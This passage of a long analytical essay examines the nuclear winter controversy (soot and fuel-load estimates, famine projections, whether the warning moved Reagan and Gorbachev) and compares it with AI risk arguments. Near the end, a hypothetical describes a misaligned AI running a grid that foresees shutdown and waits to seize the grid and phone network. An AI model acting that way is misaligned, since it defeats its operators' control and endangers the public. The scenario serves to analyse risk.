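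But a burning city could still send smoke into the stratosphere without producing a firestorm. Wind-driven fires also burn over large areas, and wildfires of that kind have sent smoke straight into the stratosphere. The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate how efficiently this happens. It estimated that the fires produced 7.5 ± 5.0 Tg of smoke particles, and averaged three estimates of the amount that reached the stratosphere to get 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg. After allowing for the uncertainties, the committee calculated that 28 ± 27% of the smoke had reached the stratosphere. That is compatible with the 6% in the Los Alamos run and with a much larger share.

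### Secrecy and shared data

Robock's group also complains that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. This is a serious weakness, because other scientists corrected TTAPS by rerunning its calculations with different assumptions, and they can do much less with a model they can't examine. Los Alamos may still be right, and the Livermore study gives some independent support to the Los Alamos result for low fuel loads.

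Only a few researchers work on the climate effects of nuclear war, and many of the papers on crops, oceans and ozone use the same few simulations. These papers can show many ways in which a given amount of soot would be disastrous, but they don't add support for the claim that the soot would reach the stratosphere.

Andrew Ross, a historian writing for the Arms Control Association, attributes the split to who employs the scientists. He says researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while scientists at weapons laboratories, which stand to gain from an aggressive nuclear posture, have played them down. He also accuses the laboratories of working apart from their civilian colleagues, who learn of new work only from conferences and publications. Ross is openly critical of the laboratories, but the pattern he describes is real and gives readers a reason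 to check Los Alamos's assumptions. The most important assumption is the fuel load, which researchers can measure regardless of who funded the study.

### What the committee concluded and left out

The Arms Control Association says that the committee mostly avoided judging one study more credible than another. The committee concluded that no one can precisely predict the outcome of a particular war because of gaps in data, understanding and tested models. The National Academies report identifies the fires and their emissions, and the responses of ecosystems and societies, as especially uncertain. It describes a paradox in which policymakers most need answers where the uncertainty is greatest.

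The National Academies committee described four wars for future modellers to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. These are much smaller than the wars in the early studies, some of which involved tens of thousands of powerful warheads, and smaller than some in recent studies. The war behind the 150 Tg estimate puts 4,400 weapons on cities, more than twice as many as the committee's largest case uses on targets of every kind. The committee thought it more plausible that a country would fire about half its stockpile than all of it, and expected military planners to choose mostly targets outside cities. The 150 Tg figure therefore looks more like a worst case than a central estimate.

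The report doesn't estimate the effects of any of its four wars, such as whether 400 warheads would cause a famine, because examining outcomes was outside the study's scope. The study's terms also excluded radioactive fallout, an omission that Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist on the committee best known for her research on the ozone hole, called a major limitation in a May 2026 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She also said the work had made her realise how much depends on the way smoke rises and on the fuel at the places where bombs explode.

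The committee's main recommendation was that different teams run their models on the same cases in coordinated comparisons, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. Nobody has yet done this for nuclear winter. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, and the United States abstained. The panel can bring more governments into the discussion and cover some of what the Academies left out, but without better data on what cities contain, it will probably face the same gap in the evidence.

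### Famine and the assumptions behind it

If enough soot reached the stratosphere, a severe food shortage would be very likely. The coldest years would come after most countries had eaten their reserves. The National Academies committee expects the worst damage to farming in temperate regions north of 30°N. Some dry regions might grow more plants, because cooler ground loses less water.

The death tolls are much less certain than the food shortage. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only to a limited extent. Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed that trade would continue and that countries would quickly move crops, build new kinds of food production and send aid. They found that this could prevent many, possibly all, of the deaths, but it would require governments to cooperate on a scale they have rarely managed, in the aftermath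 of a nuclear war. The estimate that five billion people would starve therefore depends partly on what governments would do.

Researchers built most of the crop models to study slow warming and have not calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Growth-chamber experiments on plants are only now under way. The Nature Food figures also leave out some factors that would make the outcome worse, such as the loss of fertiliser and pesticides when factories are destroyed.

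Robock and Xia repeated the warning this year in *Physics Today*. According to a Rutgers institute's summary, *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War* (Zhao, 2026), they estimate that a smaller war would put 1 to 2 billion people at risk of starvation and a large one would put most of humanity at risk. They say military planners largely ignore these consequences. They also acknowledge significant uncertainty about how fires would spread in modern cities and how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the strongest proponents of the nuclear winter hypothesis and the Academies agree on what remains uncertain.

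### Whether anyone would survive

Extinction has the weakest support of the four claims, though Toon and Robock still take the possibility seriously. Their 2025 book *Earth in Flames* compares the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs with what a nuclear war might do to people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes their more hopeful point that humans, unlike dinosaurs, can avoid the catastrophe.

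The asteroid comparison helps explain how darkness kills, but it is poor evidence that humans would die out. The asteroid's fires made far more soot than a war would, and some birds and small mammals still survived. People can also store food, fish, and grow frost-resistant crops on islands such as New Zealand. Even the worst case in the Nature Food paper, which assumes no trade, is far from extinction, with about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people still having food after two years. They would face terrible conditions, and the paper doesn't model what they would do next.

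Several of the people most worried about AI have reached the same conclusion. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, defends the claim in the title of his post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*. A commenter objected that a war could still do permanent harm, for example if the survivors never recovered industrial technology and so could not deflect an asteroid, though the commenter thought this fairly unlikely too. The objection is reasonable because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, and it is one reason Ord's figure isn't lower.

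### "Debunked" and "vindicated"

Sceptics who call nuclear winter debunked have good reason to reject the claim of extinction and the hard freeze predicted in 1983. But nobody has debunked the cooling, and the Los Alamos work casts doubt on the amount of soot without ruling out a dangerous amount. Reisner's team also concentrated on a limited war in South Asia, so their result can't be assumed to hold for a war between the United States and Russia. The fuel in modern cities gives sceptics a much better argument than the smoke over Kuwait does.

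Advocates who call the warning vindicated can cite the climate models and the likelihood of hunger far from the fighting if soot rises high enough. But after forty years, researchers still dispute whether it would. The case therefore only partly supports the claim that scientists can foresee a catastrophe nobody has seen, because they foresaw how the atmosphere would respond to soot but have not yet shown how much a war would supply.

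The uncertainty doesn't make the danger negligible. Suppose a large war had a 20% chance of producing the high-soot outcome, and that outcome would starve 2 billion people. The expected toll would be 400 million deaths, more than the explosions kill in the Nature Food paper's largest war. A government could reasonably act on that risk without claiming the theory was confirmed.

People can accept or reject the nuclear winter warning without committing to a view about AI. Lewis at CSIS fears nuclear war but not AI, while Ord and Ladish come close to the opposite ranking. These positions can all be consistent, because the amount of flammable material in a city has no bearing on whether AI systems will be misaligned.

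## The Future of Life Institute's 2022 award and the claim that nuclear winter changed arms control

The Future of Life Institute believes that the warning about nuclear winter changed policy in the 1980s. A warning can do this well before its accuracy is settled, and researchers still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, so its account of the 1980s is an obvious precedent for people who hope that a warning about AI will change policy too.

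### The award, its wording and the grants

The institute announced the award on 6 August 2022, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, while governments were meeting to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three of the eight winners (Sagan, Turco and Toon) came from the TTAPS team. The others were Crutzen, Birks, Robock, Georgiy Stenchikov (who had worked on the Soviet model of nuclear winter) and Jeannie Peterson (the Ambio editor who commissioned the 1982 issue). *FLI August 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes an evening event in Brooklyn with one panel on the science and another, which Tegmark chaired, on how the winners had communicated it.

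The Future of Life Institute describes the award winners' influence differently in two places. On its award page, the institute writes that both sides' acceptance of the theory "helped persuade" Gorbachev and Reagan to reduce their arsenals, and that both men credited the discovery with helping to end the arms race. Akhil (2022), in *FLI September 2022 Newsletter*, makes the stronger claim that the winners' efforts "ultimately convinced" the two leaders to end it. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to have a similar influence, because helping to persuade a leader is a much smaller achievement than convincing him.

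The institute also announced in its September newsletter at least $3 million in grants for research on the consequences of nuclear war, typically $100,000 to $500,000 each. Eligible subjects included fuel loads and urban fires, where the science most needs work. The institute said it wanted new science and advocacy that could compel policymakers to reduce the risk. A sceptic might fairly complain that the institute was paying for research with a political result in mind, though a researcher could use the money to show that modern cities hold too little fuel to cause a nuclear winter.

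Neither Tegmark nor the institute appears to have said outright that people who fear AI should copy the nuclear winter scientists. Readers infer the connection because the institute runs both campaigns, often side by side. The newsletter that mentioned the grants also advertised fellowships in "A.I. Existential Safety", and the institute's archive page, *Our content*, files newsletters about superintelligence under the tag "Nuclear winter". Tegmark has used a different nuclear precedent for AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he urged companies to copy the safety calculations that physicists made before the first atomic test. He calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

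### Gorbachev's recollections

The best evidence for the institute's claim comes from Gorbachev. In a 2000 interview with Salon, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, he said that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". He was speaking fifteen years after he took power, as the head of an environmental organisation, in answer to a question about nuclear weapons and the environment. His memory may be accurate, but nuclear winter was also a convenient example for his point.

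Gorbachev was more restrained in a 1994 interview, quoted in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, about the moment he took charge of the Soviet arsenal. He said he experienced no drama because he already knew that one-thousandth of the accumulated weapons could destroy all life on Earth. He added that he knew the report on nuclear winter.

The climate models don't easily yield that fraction. The two countries held more than 60,000 warheads in 1985, according to the New Yorker essay *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017). A thousandth of that is about 60, far below the 500 to 2,000 that Sagan had given as the threshold for a nuclear winter. Gorbachev seems to have been thinking mainly of overkill, the older idea that the superpowers could destroy each other many times over. He told PBS that in December 1984 he used a diagram of 1,000 little squares to make this point about the world's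 arsenals to Margaret Thatcher.

Gorbachev could easily have heard about nuclear winter from his advisers, however. Soviet scientists had worked on the theory, and two senior ones, Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, were advising him. The American physicist Frank von Hippel had been discussing disarmament with them for some time. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021), he told Tomoko Kurokawa that the Americans hoped these colleagues were influential but learned of their connection to Gorbachev only after he became leader. Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, calls Velikhov highly influential in moving Soviet policy towards disarmament. That influence covered far more than nuclear winter, so we can't infer from it how much the theory mattered.

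*The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a secret CIA assessment from December 1984, states that American intelligence officers understood the Soviet research fairly well and knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but did not know what those leaders privately believed. Some people in Washington suspected propaganda, and the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored a study of the subject, Goure's *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985).

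Public Soviet enthusiasm for the theory of nuclear winter before Gorbachev is poor evidence that it had persuaded anyone in power. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, describes how Soviet authorities refused to tell their own public about nuclear winter and grew alarmed when people used it to criticise Soviet as well as American policy. Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who promoted the theory in Moscow, faced trial for "aggravated hooliganism".

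### Reagan's remark of February 1985

The evidence about Reagan is much weaker. In an Oval Office interview on 11 February 1985, a reporter asked him whether he wanted a missile defence that protected the whole country or only the American missiles (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan replied that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might leave no victor. He recalled that a volcano in the 1800s had brought snow in July, and wondered what a whole nuclear exchange would do. He said the nuclear winter that scientists had been talking about was "possible".

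Reagan then concluded that the United States should build defences to stop the missiles from reaching their targets. Earlier in the interview he had said he would continue missile defence research even if the Soviet Union agreed to the deep cuts he wanted. He was using nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, and he did not credit it with ending the arms race, which was still going on in February 1985.

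People who retell the story tend to leave out this context. A Retro Report documentary cuts from Reagan's remark to von Hippel, who says nuclear winter increased Gorbachev's concern, and then to the two leaders signing a treaty in 1987. Viewers could easily conclude that the remark led to the treaty.

### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Truthout's *Scientists Warn Nuclear War Would Make the World Colder, Darker and Hungrier* describes the declaration as following a scientific briefing, in which Robock, his colleagues and their Soviet counterparts had presented their findings to both leaders. If the briefing led to the declaration, that would be excellent evidence for the institute's claim.

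But both sides already believed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* traces that wording to a radio address Reagan gave on 17 April 1982, eighteen months before Sagan's article in Parade. According to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. One of Reagan's advisers thought Gorbachev's signature in Geneva marked a major reversal of Soviet policy, but the Soviet guidelines for the summit had listed the sentence as the most Moscow could hope to get from Reagan.

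| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", the removal of all intermediate-range missiles from Europe |
| April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war cannot be won |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces his missile defence plan |
| October–December 1983 | Parade and then Science publish the nuclear winter findings |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
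| April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl |
| October 1986 | The leaders nearly agree in Reykjavik to abolish nuclear weapons |
| December 1987 | They sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
| July 1991 | START I limits each side to 6,000 deployed strategic warheads |

Reagan had stated his main positions before nuclear winter had a name. The INF Treaty, the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons, largely carried out his proposal of 1981. (Some of his officials said they had designed that proposal for the Soviet Union to reject.)

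The number of warheads doesn't follow the warning closely either. Two years after Sagan's campaign, the superpowers still had more than 60,000. The New Yorker essay dates the reductions to the end of the Cold War, and by 2017 the United States and Russia had fewer than 15,000 between them. This huge cut never reached Sagan's threshold, and Robock told Truthout that the two countries could still cause a nuclear winter. If leaders had been cutting their arsenals mainly to prevent a nuclear winter, they would surely have tried to get below the number that could cause one.

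Such leaders might also have told their generals to avoid targets that would produce a lot of smoke. But a report quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* found that, as of September 1985, American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust a given target would create.

### The other reasons for disarming

Wittner argues that the peace movement pushed Reagan towards arms control, and he has good evidence from officials who dealt with it. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals had been a serious threat in the 1984 election. From the spring of 1982, McFarlane sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze, and each had to make at least four appearances within a month. Congress eventually funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that the administration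 wanted, in return for a serious arms control policy. One official joked to a European campaigner that the administration had taken the zero option from the protesters' banners.

Most of this pressure began before Sagan's article, and Wittner explains the INF Treaty without mentioning nuclear winter. If the peace movement also helped prompt the research, as Martin thinks, the movement may explain some of the correlation between the warning and the treaties.

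The influence of nuclear winter is especially hard to separate from that of other events in the autumn of 1983. Days after the Parade article, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. A declassified American review at the National Archives has a section called "Winter of Crisis" on the months that followed. On 20 November, the television network ABC broadcast The Day After, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which Reagan later said had affected him deeply. Sagan appeared in the studio discussion immediately afterward, so tens of millions of people saw the film and heard about the theory on the same night. The Future of Life Institute evidently thinks such films mattered too, since it gave its 2023 award to the makers of The Day After and another Cold War film for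 reducing the risk of nuclear war.

On the Soviet side, Zubok puts most weight on Gorbachev's wish to reform his country. The arms race took money and attention away from the civilian economy, and before Reykjavik Gorbachev told his colleagues that they would lose another round because they were already "at the limit of our capabilities". Zubok dates the serious budget crisis to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty, and thinks that Gorbachev's idealism mattered more than financial pressure in his decision to disarm.

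Soviet leaders then faced a real nuclear disaster at Chernobyl. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". The army had to help evacuate the population, the press began to discuss nuclear dangers openly, and Gorbachev decided immediately to seek a breakthrough on strategic weapons. He later compared the Reykjavik summit to Chernobyl to convey how much the summit had shaken him. Soviet leaders had known about nuclear winter for more than two years when the reactor exploded, but there is no comparable testimony about its effect on them.

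### How much influence the record supports

Historians of nuclear winter disagree about its importance, though less than it first appears. Knoblauch reports that Lawrence Badash, who wrote the most comprehensive history, thought the theory plausible but found that it did little to shape policy. Badash had earlier argued that the Reagan administration co-opted the theory to promote deterrence and missile defence. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defence Secretary Weinberger's 1985 report to Congress, is consistent with this argument. It lists new strategic weapons and missile defence among the policy implications, alongside arms reductions.

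Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that other historians have been too dismissive of nuclear winter. He thinks the theory influenced debate in the United States and gave dissidents like Brodsky a way to challenge the Soviet state. But his conclusion about policy is cautious. In Knoblauch's summary, Congress largely ignored nuclear winter, while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. Rubinson lists it among the causes of the Cold War's end, along with human rights, democracy and mutually assured destruction. His claim about debate is compatible with Badash's claim about policy.

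In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, the Soviet analyst Alexei Arbatov likewise mentioned nuclear winter as one of many new ideas that arrived in the early 1980s, along with doctors' warning that medicine would be useless after a nuclear war.

The idea of nuclear winter probably strengthened Gorbachev's existing dislike of nuclear weapons, and it gave American and Soviet scientists a problem to work on together when their governments were barely talking. It does not seem to have changed what Reagan wanted, and no term of either treaty depends on it. The INF Treaty would probably have been much the same if Crutzen and Birks had never studied the smoke from a nuclear war.

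"Helped persuade" is therefore fair for Gorbachev and doubtful for Reagan, and "ultimately convinced" is wrong for both. *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, claims only that Sagan changed the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. That is easier to believe, though Reagan had concluded that no one could before Sagan joined the debate.

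The arms race has also returned. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the New START treaty expired in February 2026 and that the United States, Russia and China are seeking to modernise their arsenals.

### An attack that would ruin the attacker

The theory did contain a new argument for leaders. Deterrence discourages a country from attacking because the victim would strike back, but a surprise attack that destroyed nearly all of the victim's missiles might go unpunished. According to Smithsonian magazine, the TTAPS scientists thought the whole world would face the consequences even if one superpower disabled the other's arsenal first. Smoke from the victim's cities would spread around the hemisphere and ruin the attacker's harvests, even if the victim fired no missiles.

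The nuclear winter argument adds least where deterrence already works. In the 1980s neither side could expect to escape retaliation, so a leader who understood the danger already had a reason not to attack. Accepting the argument also didn't commit him to disarming. He could aim at missile silos far from any city, switch to smaller and more accurate warheads, or build a shield, as Reagan proposed. Gorbachev wanted to abolish the weapons. Both men had heard of nuclear winter, but they drew opposite conclusions about missile defence, and that disagreement wrecked the Reykjavik summit.

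Gorbachev did use a similar argument. Soon after Chernobyl, he told Richard Nixon that a country losing the arms race could detonate all its weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide but also "a slow killing for the adversary". He may well have been thinking of fallout, since fallout from Chernobyl had just reached much of Europe.

People who fear AI make a comparable claim about the race to build it, that a government gains nothing by coming first. Tegmark calls it a "suicide race", because a superintelligence that nobody could control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

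However, AI ruins its builder only if the builder fails to control it, and each builder may expect to succeed. No attacker could make the smoke from a burning city harmless by being careful, and nuclear winter never gave anyone a reason to burn cities first. A government or company can believe that its own engineers will be careful and that its rivals' won't. Believing the warning about AI then becomes a reason to go faster, so as to build it before somebody reckless does. Jacob Coxon attributes almost exactly this reasoning to his former colleagues at Anthropic.

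### What would carry over to AI

Gorbachev had other reasons to disarm besides the nuclear winter warning. Missiles earned no money, and he wanted to spend what they cost on something else. AI companies, by contrast, earn more as their systems improve, and governments hope for new medicines, economic growth and military power. A leader who slows AI down has to give up or delay some of those benefits, whereas the nuclear winter scientists never had to persuade anyone to forgo benefits of that kind.

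Gorbachev also controlled the weapons he gave up. He could overrule his generals, and when a young German landed a light aircraft on Red Square in 1987, he used the army's embarrassment to remove many of the officers who disliked his concessions. But private companies build most advanced AI, so an American president who wanted to stop them would need legal powers, and probably the support of Congress, as well as an agreement with China.

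The people who build AI also disagree about whether it is dangerous. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not think language models would ever be capable of thinking like humans, according to the same 2022 newsletter that announced the institute's nuclear grants. Nuclear weapons designers argued about smoke, but none of them doubted that the bombs would destroy cities, so a leader who rejected nuclear winter still had an excellent reason to avoid nuclear war. Someone who rejects the misalignment argument may see no reason to slow AI development, or may worry only about misuse. People who warn about AI must therefore establish that there is a catastrophe to avoid, whereas those who warned about nuclear winter only had to show that a known catastrophe would be worse than expected.

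Arms control is more useful as a source of methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban superintelligence and borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START. It would forbid using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI model. Inspectors would monitor the hardware, because chips are easier to count than programs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility.

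These thresholds can be compared with Sagan's 500 to 2,000 warheads. The draft's notes describe many of its numbers as guesses that need further study, and Sagan should have said this more clearly about his own. But the draft also demands much more than arms control ever did. Each warhead that a country scraps makes a nuclear winter slightly less likely or less severe, so a partial agreement still helps. Under the draft's assumptions, a treaty that most countries obeyed could fail completely, because a single superintelligence in a country that had not signed would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

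### The appeals of 2026 and the response

The institute's August 2026 newsletter reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for an option to slow down, in an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. Kimball quotes a July warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that AI might then develop faster than people could understand or control it. The employees want the ability to slow down in case they need it, which is less than Sagan asked for when he told governments how many warheads to remove.

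On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This step is useful, and it is the only one of the three that a company can take without its rivals. Coordinating pace is much harder, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not.

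On 25 September, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. Before the summit, Kimball had urged the two leaders to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The new channel may help the two governments avoid misreading an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. It might matter most for letting technical experts from the two countries get to know each other, as von Hippel and Velikhov did before anyone knew that it would be useful.

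Trump has refused to slow down. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That same day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors.

A president who refuses at first can change his mind. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "Soviet agents" had instigated the campaign for a nuclear freeze, and five years later he signed the INF Treaty. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he faced a Congress that withheld money for missiles, allies who feared their own voters, and an opponent in 1984 who supported the freeze. Trump has shown no comparable dislike of AI, and the pressure on him is much weaker.

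So far the appeals about AI have come mostly from experts and insiders, as the nuclear winter campaign did, though some have tried to reach a wider public. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports on a warning that Tegmark promoted with laureates and celebrities, and his institute soon counted more than 65,000 signatures for a ban. The nuclear freeze campaign had the backing of the Democratic Party and mass demonstrations across Western Europe, so campaigners who want to repeat what happened in the 1980s would probably learn more from it than from Sagan.

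## The 2024 proposal to treat AI as more like nuclear winter than nuclear war

Sceptics who cite nuclear winter need the warning to have been wrong, and the Future of Life Institute needs it to have been right and to have moved governments. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack need neither. Their February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses nuclear winter only as a picture of how harm from AI might spread, through many connected systems and with an uncertain outcome. (This Zimmer is a political theorist, not the writer who covered the Kuwaiti fires for Discover.)

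### The case against the bomb comparison

The essay responds to the 2023 statement that named AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such comparisons were spreading quickly. According to a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Elon Musk said AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

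Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think people are comparing AI to the wrong part of a nuclear war. People usually picture missiles landing, with sudden and extreme effects. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack trace this picture to the early Cold War and object that it ignores how people's understanding of nuclear danger later changed. Zimmer studied that change in his doctoral thesis. According to his biography at CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, the thesis covered how the political debates that fallout inspired in the 1950s took a new form from the 1980s, when the public began to worry about nuclear winter and global warming. Unlike an explosion, a nuclear winter would harm people through failed harvests, often in countries that nobody had attacked.

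The essay warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that, it argues, drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. If the only question is whether AI destroys everyone, smaller harms hardly count and half-measures look pointless. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the related point that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. Yudkowsky's willingness to enforce a ban on powerful AI by acts of war is the obvious example.

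The warning is less convincing as an explanation of why countries race. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, agrees that leaders who talk of an AI arms race make competition fiercer. But the leaders he describes fear losing their status as great powers, and Vladimir Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet bomb programme because he expects the leader in AI to dominate the world. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Both presidents seem attracted by what the winner would gain, and they would probably want it just as much if nobody had compared AI to a nuclear attack.

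### The harms in the essay

As evidence from AI itself, Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack cite harms they say are already happening. AI-generated disinformation sows distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation, and mass-produced synthetic media weaken democratic engagement and people's sense of a shared reality. They blame these harms on "artificial un-intelligence", while commentators prepare for machines to take control.

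These examples are good evidence that AI can do damage without being especially clever, but much weaker evidence that the damage cascades as it would in a nuclear winter. Crops need light, so less sunlight means less food regardless of what people believe. But a country can be bitterly polarised for decades while its hospitals and power stations keep working, so anyone arguing that one failure leads to the next has to explain how. The joke about un-intelligence also works less well now that AI agents have broken into the computers of real companies.

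The comparison would hold even if the climate models were wrong, but sceptics who cite nuclear winter as a false alarm have chosen a poor example if the danger is real. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer for The American Conservative remembers hearing in the 1980s that nuclear winter would kill everyone, and says that a lifetime of such warnings has left him "a little skeptical" about AI. Landau-Taylor also cites nuclear winter against the fear of AI, but the American Conservative writer goes on to ask a chatbot how AI might cause extinction and finds some of the answers plausible.

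Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's argument has this protection, but it proves less. Describing how harm might spread gives no reason to think that it will, and they could have made much the same point by comparing AI to a banking crisis.

### Where the essay sits among nuclear comparisons

The proposal is unusual because most nuclear comparisons concern who controls a dangerous technology. Hatz's 2025 review of nuclear analogies left out works that discussed the analogy without properly engaging with a nuclear case, and works that only proposed extending existing law to military AI.

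The 43 remaining works are often specific. In a RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues examine the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international body. Because the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that AI developers can't put off safety work until the last moment and rely on secrecy to give them time for it. Stafford and colleagues adapt models of arms races and patent races, and find that spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

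Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack use nuclear winter to supply a concept, and Hatz says this use of an analogy doesn't require a close match. She also reports serious limits: there has been only one nuclear age, nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise, and AI changes so fast that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish studying it. The first two limits matter a great deal to someone who says that a warning worked in the 1980s and could work again, but much less to Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack, who infer nothing from how the Cold War turned out.

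### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh works out a similar contrast in more detail. On the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, the risk is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

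She describes the accumulative path in stages. It starts with a small fault, such as a bug in one AI model, which spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Errors then compound or feed back on themselves and grow. Past some critical point, a further small disturbance abruptly changes the whole system. Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and hardly anyone can tell real evidence from fake.

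Kasirzadeh goes further than Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack, who want to draw attention away from extinction and towards present harms. She thinks present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. If she is right, it is a mistake to treat the two worries as separate, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he told CNN that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

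Many people would agree with Hinton. McNamara reports the view that a failure of AI in national infrastructure might be a serious problem but would not threaten human existence. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions, and an accumulative catastrophe would have to be one they don't recover from. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio* models when that might happen. In its simulations, the world recovers within 25 years from even a terrible single catastrophe, but perhaps not from several in quick succession. Three to five catastrophes at once, with a modest interaction between them, put humanity on a path to extinction through economic decline alone. Recovery from a single catastrophe is plausible, but extinction through economic decline alone is hard to believe, because people survived for most of history with economies far smaller than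 any modern depression would leave them.

### A blackout in both models

The difference is easier to see in a single case. Imagine a country whose electricity companies let AI systems run the grid.

On the decisive hypothesis, one of these systems is misaligned and far more capable than its operators. It works out that they might switch it off, waits until it controls enough of the grid and the telephone network to stop them, and then acts. A country that was functioning normally loses control of its infrastructure within a day.

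On the accumulative hypothesis, a catastrophe can happen without any AI system trying to take control. Suppose electricity companies lay off the engineers who know how to restart the grid by hand. A faked recording of a bank's chairman causes a run on the bank, and forged emergency alerts teach people to ignore real ones. The country copes with each of these problems, but then a heatwave brings down part of the grid. Few people believe the government's instructions, the banks can't reassure their customers, and hardly anyone left at the electricity companies knows how to restart the power stations.

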